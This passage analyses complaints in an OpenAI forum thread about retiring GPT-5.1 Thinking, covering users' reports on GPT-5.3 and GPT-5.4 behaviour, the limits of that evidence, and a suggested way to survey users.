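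Users complained again in *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The original poster wrote in the title that GPT-5.2 feels worse, and later posters criticized GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Several people described GPT-5.3 Instant as friendly on the surface but quick to argue, hedge or analyze their feelings. One user could get GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 to behave much more like GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the right prompts, but had to ask explicitly each time. This fits the idea that users' prompting habits stop working when a model is replaced, though it also suggests that the models' default behavior had changed.

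Other complaints are harder to attribute to unfamiliarity. A novelist reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote unnatural Chinese, abandoned the first-person viewpoint and changed characters' motives. More practice with the model would not make those errors acceptable. Another user found GPT-5.4 Thinking better than GPT-5.3 Instant at understanding what they meant, so users in the thread did not reject every new model equally.

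The thread shows only that some users made such complaints. A few people wrote most of it, and users who were content with the change had little reason to join. There is also no count of complaints about GPT-5.1's retirement to compare with the 61,846 #Keep4o posts. OpenAI could compare users' reactions by asking a random sample of them the same questions before each replacement and again several weeks later.
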